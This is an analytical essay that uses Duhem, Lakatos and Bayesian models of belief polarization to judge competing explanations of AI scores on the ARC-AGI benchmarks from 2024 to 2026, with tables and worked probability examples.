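The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, not which one. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) illustrates this with the planet Uranus, which did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the difference, and observers found that planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan,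 to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and died convinced that it existed. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without another planet.

In *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos accepts such a repair only if the new version of the theory leads to the discovery of novel facts. He called a series of repairs progressive if each one predicts something new and at least some of the predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his approach as a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science.

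By this standard, Neptune was a success. Vulcan failed, but it was a reasonable attempt because astronomers could look for the planet. Proposing a planet that nobody could ever detect would have been much worse, since it would have saved Newton's theory without adding anything to it.

Lakatos judged research over long periods. Two years of results on one family of tests can show which repairs led to correct new predictions, but not whether long or short timelines are correct.

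### Seven assumptions compared

In this table, "before" means before 20 December 2024, except for the harness, where it means before the disputed ARC-AGI-3 scores of July and September 2026.

| Assumption | Stated before or after the result | Checkable apart from the score | What it predicted | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shows brute force (sceptics) | Before as a general worry, after as a claim about o3 | Yes, from token counts | High scores would keep needing huge numbers of attempts | A model scored 98% for about 50 cents a puzzle |
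| Costs will fall (short-timeline camp, but also Chollet) | Before | Yes, from prices | The same score for far less money | AI matched the cost of human work in 13 months, against Ord's estimate of five years |
| Training explains the score (sceptics) | Before as a condition, after as an explanation | Yes, but only OpenAI could make the comparison | A version without the training would lose much of the gain | OpenAI published no such version, and the released o3 kept about two-thirds of the lead over o1 |
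| Training on that set is fair (o3's defenders) | Before, in the 2019 rules | Yes, from the rules | Nothing about scores | The charge of cheating failed, but the effect of the training is still unknown |
| The successor test shows the real gap (sceptics) | Plan before, forecast on the day | Yes, by testing people on the same puzzles | o3 would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | o3 did, but later models passed 95% |
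| The successor will fall too (short-timeline camp) | Before for ARC-AGI-1, later extended to its successors | Only by waiting for later scores | Rapid gains on each new test | The best scores reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| The harness explains the score (both sides, at different times) | Before | Yes, by testing one model with two harnesses | The same model would get very different scores | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another |

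Chollet, a sceptic, made the best prediction by Lakatos's standard. Anyone who took o3-preview's 87.5% at face value would have expected it to do well on ARC-AGI-2, a new set of puzzles of the same general kind, but Chollet said it would probably do badly. He was right, though his success supports only the narrow claim that ARC-AGI-1 overstated o3's ability. The broader claim, that ARC-AGI-2 required something this line of models could not acquire, implied that scores would stay low, but they rose.

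Later scores give the narrow claim some support. In ARC Prize's results for autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games instead of grid puzzles, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. A high score on the grid puzzles is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will learn an unfamiliar game. The harness may account for part of the difference, since the results list gives one score per model and doesn't say which harness was used.

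ARC Prize made another testable prediction, which turned out to be wrong. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the organisers expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems managed to finish. Their human baseline came from tests with about 500 members of the public and was the median number of moves among those who completed each level. Using its developer's adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than this baseline. ARC Prize itself reported that the prediction had failed, and concluded that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. An earlier sign of this came in July, when, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

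The prediction about costs came true, but this gives little reason to favour one camp over the other. Chollet had made the same prediction, so a sceptic could accept the outcome without changing any other belief.

The brute-force explanation did worse, because later models scored higher with far fewer tokens. Contest results also count against it. ARC Prize's leaderboard gives the computing budget for contest systems as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. That is too little to pay for thousands of attempts by a large model, but four teams still passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

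A sceptic can still rescue the argument by changing what counts as cost. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each ARC-AGI-3 game they attempted. Its report on Astra suggested that the energy used by a player's brain was a closer comparison with AI, and priced that energy at 0.067 cents a game, about 19,000 times less than the payment. The comparison may be fair, and AI's energy use matters for other reasons. But a sceptic who switches from dollars to energy after losing the argument about dollars is only protecting their view, unless they also use the new measure to predict something that AI systems will fail to do.

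Training on ARC puzzles was the explanation for o3's score that most needed testing, but there was never a clean test of it. The sceptics deserve some credit for naming the experiment that could have proved them wrong.

Outsiders have at least shown how well a small system can do after training on ARC. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on only ARC puzzles, using one graphics card for an hour and a half. It scored 44% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 score is close to the Tiny Recursive Model's, but far below the 82.8% that o3-preview scored on the same public set in its low-compute run. Vakde's network also trained on the demonstration pairs of the puzzles it was tested on, and there is no evidence that o3-preview did.

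The harness explanation passed the most direct test of the seven, when ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. On games that Astra solved with both, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens. Earlier, when ARC-AGI-3 launched, Particle News reported that a harness built at Duke University had raised Claude's score on one game from 0.25% to 97.1%. But scores with the standard harness also rose steeply, so the harness cannot explain most of the progress.

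Both sides used this explanation when it suited them, but Chollet had set out a rule after the first disputed score and before the second. According to The Decoder, he would accept companies using different general settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". Anyone who agreed with that rule in the summer could not reasonably dismiss Astra's 99.9% merely because the model had kept its own reasoning.

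The expectation that AI systems would beat each new test was correct but vague. Most people who held it gave no date or score, so either a slow or a fast rise would have fitted it. Greenblatt's forecasts from June 2024 gave percentages and budgets, which made them easier to prove wrong and therefore more informative.

### How one score can widen a disagreement

The camps' different reactions do not by themselves show that either was being unreasonable. A small calculation with invented numbers explains why.

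Suppose that AI timelines are either short or long, and that whether ARC-AGI measures general ability does not depend on which is true. Suppose also that people who expect short timelines and people who expect long ones agree on how likely a score as high as o3-preview's was in each case.

| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines (S) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Long timelines (L) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

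A high score is six times as likely under short timelines as under long ones if the test measures general ability, and equally likely under both if it doesn't.

The camps differ only in what they believed beforehand. Camp one gives short timelines a probability of 0.7 and trusts the test, with P(A) = 0.8. Camp two gives both a probability of 0.2.

The probability each camp assigned to the score under short timelines is the average of its probabilities in the two cases, weighted by that camp's trust in the test. The same calculation gives the probability under long timelines.

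- Camp one, under S: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56
- Camp one, under L: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16
- Camp two, under S: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44
- Camp two, under L: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34

The likelihood ratio, which is the first figure divided by the second, measures how strongly the score favours short timelines. It is 0.56/0.16 = 3.5 for camp one, which trusts the test, and 0.44/0.34 = 1.29 for camp two, which does not, so the same score is strong evidence to the first camp and weak evidence to the second.

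Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies each camp's prior odds by its likelihood ratio. Camp one's probability of short timelines rises from 0.7 to 0.89 (odds from 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to 8.17). Camp two's rises from 0.2 to 0.24 (odds from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.32).

The score also changes how much each camp trusts the test, which is the probability it assigns to A. Camp one gave the score an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.44. Cases where A is false contribute 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of that, or 18%, so the probability of A becomes 82%. For camp two, the overall probability is 0.36 and cases where A is false contribute 0.32, so the probability of A falls to only 11%.

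| | Camp one before | Camp one after | Camp two before | Camp two after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, P(S) | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Trust in the test, P(A) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Both camps now think short timelines are more likely than before, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 0.50 to 0.65 because camp one moved further. Camp two also trusts the test about half as much as it did. Its members were fairly sure that timelines were long, and a valid test would be unlikely to produce such a score if they were right, so they attributed the score mainly to flaws in the test.

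Under these assumptions, the disagreement would eventually shrink. A second, equally surprising score would move camp one to 0.95 and camp two to 0.28, a slightly wider gap. After ten such scores, camp one would be almost certain and camp two would be at 0.79. This holds only if each result is separate evidence. Scores on three tests by the same designers, from companies that may all have prepared for them, are much weaker evidence than three unrelated results.

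### What would make the camps move apart

In the example, a high score favours short timelines if A is true and favours neither view if A is false, so distrusting the test can't make the score evidence for long timelines. A reader who didn't trust the test at all would not change their view about timelines.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when two reasonable people can change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. If the evidence depends only on the main hypothesis, and they agree on how, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if a second factor also affects the evidence and reverses what it implies about the hypothesis.

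One example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob see the board and agree that white is winning, but Alice believes Smith is playing white and Bob believes Smith is playing black. Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes the opposite, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

The o3-preview score would have this effect only if a high score on an invalid test were more likely under long timelines than under short ones. Someone might think so if they expected companies with no route to general ability to prepare harder for famous tests. Suppose that when A is false, the probability of the score is 0.3 under short timelines and 0.5 under long ones, with everything else unchanged. Camp one's likelihood ratio is then 0.54/0.18 = 3, so its probability of short timelines rises from 0.70 to 0.88. Camp two's ratio is 0.36/0.42 = 0.86, so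 its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.18.

With these numbers, people whose trust in the test is above about 29% move towards short timelines, and those below it move towards long ones. Chollet's shorter timeline in 2025 fits the original example better than this version, although he did not say the ARC score was the reason.

Such reversals are possible but not typical. Jern and colleagues ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities for three kinds of situations where people's beliefs can move apart. In about 5% to 12% of the trials, the person with the stronger belief became more convinced and the other less so. The rate depended on the situation and on how the researchers drew the probabilities.

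### When holding firm is reasonable

The philosopher Michael Strevens derived a formula in 2001 for how far a surprising result should weaken a main belief. He considered the simplest case, in which the result rules out the combination of the main belief and the auxiliary assumption but has no other effect. As Gershman presents it, with long timelines as the main belief, the formula is:

P(L after the result) = P(L) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(A) × P(L))

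If two people both start with a probability of 0.8 for long timelines, the one who has little trust in the test, with P(A) = 0.2, should lower it only to 0.76, while the one who trusts the test at 0.8 should lower it to 0.44. Strong confidence in a main belief therefore justifies doubting the auxiliary assumption first only if that assumption was already doubtful.

This is why it matters when someone first doubted the test. Chollet had listed faults in ARC-AGI-1 six months before the result, and Greenblatt had called it a poor measure of progress towards transformative AI, so both could reasonably keep most of their previous view. A sceptic who had spent 2024 citing GPT-4o's 5% as proof that language models cannot reason had relied on a high P(A), and could not fairly switch to a low one after seeing o3-preview's score. The same applies to an optimist who had dismissed the 5% as meaningless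 and then celebrated the 87.5%.

Dorst's *Rational Polarization* describes a more general limit. Under the standard Bayesian rules, a person's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Camp two in the original example meets this condition. It started at 0.20 and gave a high score a probability of 0.36. It would move to 0.24 after a high score and to 0.175 otherwise, so the weighted average is still 0.20. A person who follows these rules therefore can't expect to become more confident whatever the result. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* adds that real opinions often do drift in a predictable direction, which the standard rules forbid.

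This limit also applies to tests whose organisers say that only failure counts as evidence. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quotes Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3. He said that beating the test would not mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it had not arrived while the test remained unsolved. He took this position before any model had come close to beating the test, so it was not an after-the-fact excuse. But if failing is strong evidence against AGI, passing must be at least weak evidence for it. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being AGI, AGI would certainly pass, and half of lesser systems would pass too. Failing would then lower the chance to zero, and passing would raise it to about 18%. ARC Prize's response to Astra was consistent with this, as it called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation without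 calling it AGI.

To justify holding firm, Gershman also requires that there be only a few alternative explanations and that each make the observed result almost certain. "The model had practised on similar puzzles" is fairly definite because it also implies a lower score on unfamiliar puzzles, while "something must be wrong with the test" fits any score.

He uses "ad hoc" neutrally, to describe an explanation that was unlikely beforehand but would fit the evidence very well if true, as the existence of Neptune did. This becomes a problem when one such explanation needs a second to support it, and then a third. If a sceptic's position depends on three independent explanations, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is one in eight.

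### What the numbers cannot show about real people

Nobody in the dispute published a figure for how much they trusted ARC-AGI-1, so the 0.8 and 0.2 are invented. The camps' agreement on how likely the score was is also invented. The calculation takes each camp's earlier beliefs as given, so it cannot show whose were better. That requires evidence about the test itself, such as whether models that solve the puzzles also do well on unrelated work.

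The calculation also cannot show that people reasoned this way. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies, and each group became more convinced of its own view. Jern and colleagues showed that this could be reasonable if the participants suspected researchers of bias, but they did not claim that this was what happened. Gershman likewise calls it unresolved whether people are rational in this sense.

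Part of the pattern appears in experiments. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports that people rated a source as more reliable after it told them something they expected. Camp one came to trust ARC-AGI-1 slightly more and camp two came to trust it less, which are changes of that kind. But the philosopher Mandelbaum argues from the wider evidence on belief change that people revise beliefs as if to protect themselves, with something like a psychological immune system, rather than as Bayes' rule requires.

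Either account could produce the public reactions to o3. A sceptic who doubted the test beforehand and someone who merely disliked the result might both have written that the score was misleading. According to Gershman, telling the accounts apart requires measuring people's starting beliefs, and how likely they thought the evidence was, separately from their conclusions. For o3-preview, researchers would have had to ask the same people about ARC-AGI-1 and about their timelines before 20 December 2024 and again afterwards, but the survey open at the time did neither.
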